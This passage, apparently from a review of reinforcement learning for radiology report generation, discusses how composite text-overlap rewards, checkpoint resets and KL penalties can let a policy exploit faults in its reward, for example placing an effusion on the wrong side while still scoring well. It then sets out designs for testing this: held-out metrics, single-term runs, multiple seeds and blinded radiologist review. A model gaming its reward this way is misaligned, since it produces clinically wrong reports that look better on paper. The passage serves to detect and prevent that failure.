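The safety of resetting to the best version depends on the score used to choose it. REVA-PO averages BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR with RadGraph F1, which has a weight of only 0.1. On the finished model's test results, RadGraph F1 would make up less than 2% of the total, and the score does not include disease labels. A report that puts an effusion on the wrong side can still score well on every term. If the policy learned to make such errors while its wording improved, the reset would keep them.

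The new reference policy would then make them too, so the KL penalty would no longer discourage them. Each reset also sets the measured distance back to zero, which lets the policy move much further from the original model over several resets. It would be safer to choose the version using a measure that does not share the reward's faults. Radiologists could not read reports from every checkpoint, but they could compare reports from two or three candidates before a reset.

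### What would a sound test of a new reward include?

A developer can detect some faults in the reward before training by editing existing reports and seeing which changes raise the reward, as in the editing test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The developer still needs a training experiment to find out which faults the policy will exploit.

That experiment should include a run on each term alone, a run on the full mixture, and the fine-tuned model they all started from. Without the single-term runs, a good result cannot show that mixing prevented over-optimisation. Gundersen and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of individual rewards, one of which, RadCliQ, is itself a ready-made mixture. Wang, Gao and colleagues tested each level of the HiMed-RL reward separately and found that each improved the model.

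For UniRG, Liu and colleagues compared simpler training designs with their full method on 1/RadCliQ, where higher is better. A model trained in one step on a single reward, without a KL penalty, scored 11.4% below the full method. Switching to the composite reward reduced the shortfall to 4.9%, and adding the second training step reduced it to 2.4%. The comparison separates the effects of these changes unusually well, but RadCliQ is too similar to the reward to count as a held-out measure.

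The held-out measures should be a different type of measure from the reward. If the reward is built from reference reports, they should include a score that uses the X-ray or a reading by someone who can see it. If the reward is a rubric, the whole answer should be judged without the checklist, as Mahmoud and colleagues did.

Each version also needs several runs with different random seeds. With the same standard deviation of 0.010, three runs of each version would reduce the detectable difference in F1 from about 0.028 to 0.016. Developers should fix the stopping rule in advance and publish the scores of both the selected and final checkpoints, so that readers can see any collapse after the selected checkpoint.

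Finally, clinicians should compare outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which is which. The ARIVE study comes closest to a full test for radiology reports. It used held-out metrics, single-term removals and a radiologist's grades, but the radiologist did not grade the fine-tuned model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest for medical answers. It changed one thing at a time and used three runs per version, but no doctor rated the answers.

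A reading study of this kind would need to be larger than ARIVE's. In ARIVE's comparison with Qwen3.5, the radiologist gave different grades in 65 of 100 cases. If reinforcement learning produced the better report in 60% of the cases where the grades differed, a study would need about 194 such cases, or roughly 300 X-rays, to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the 5% significance level.
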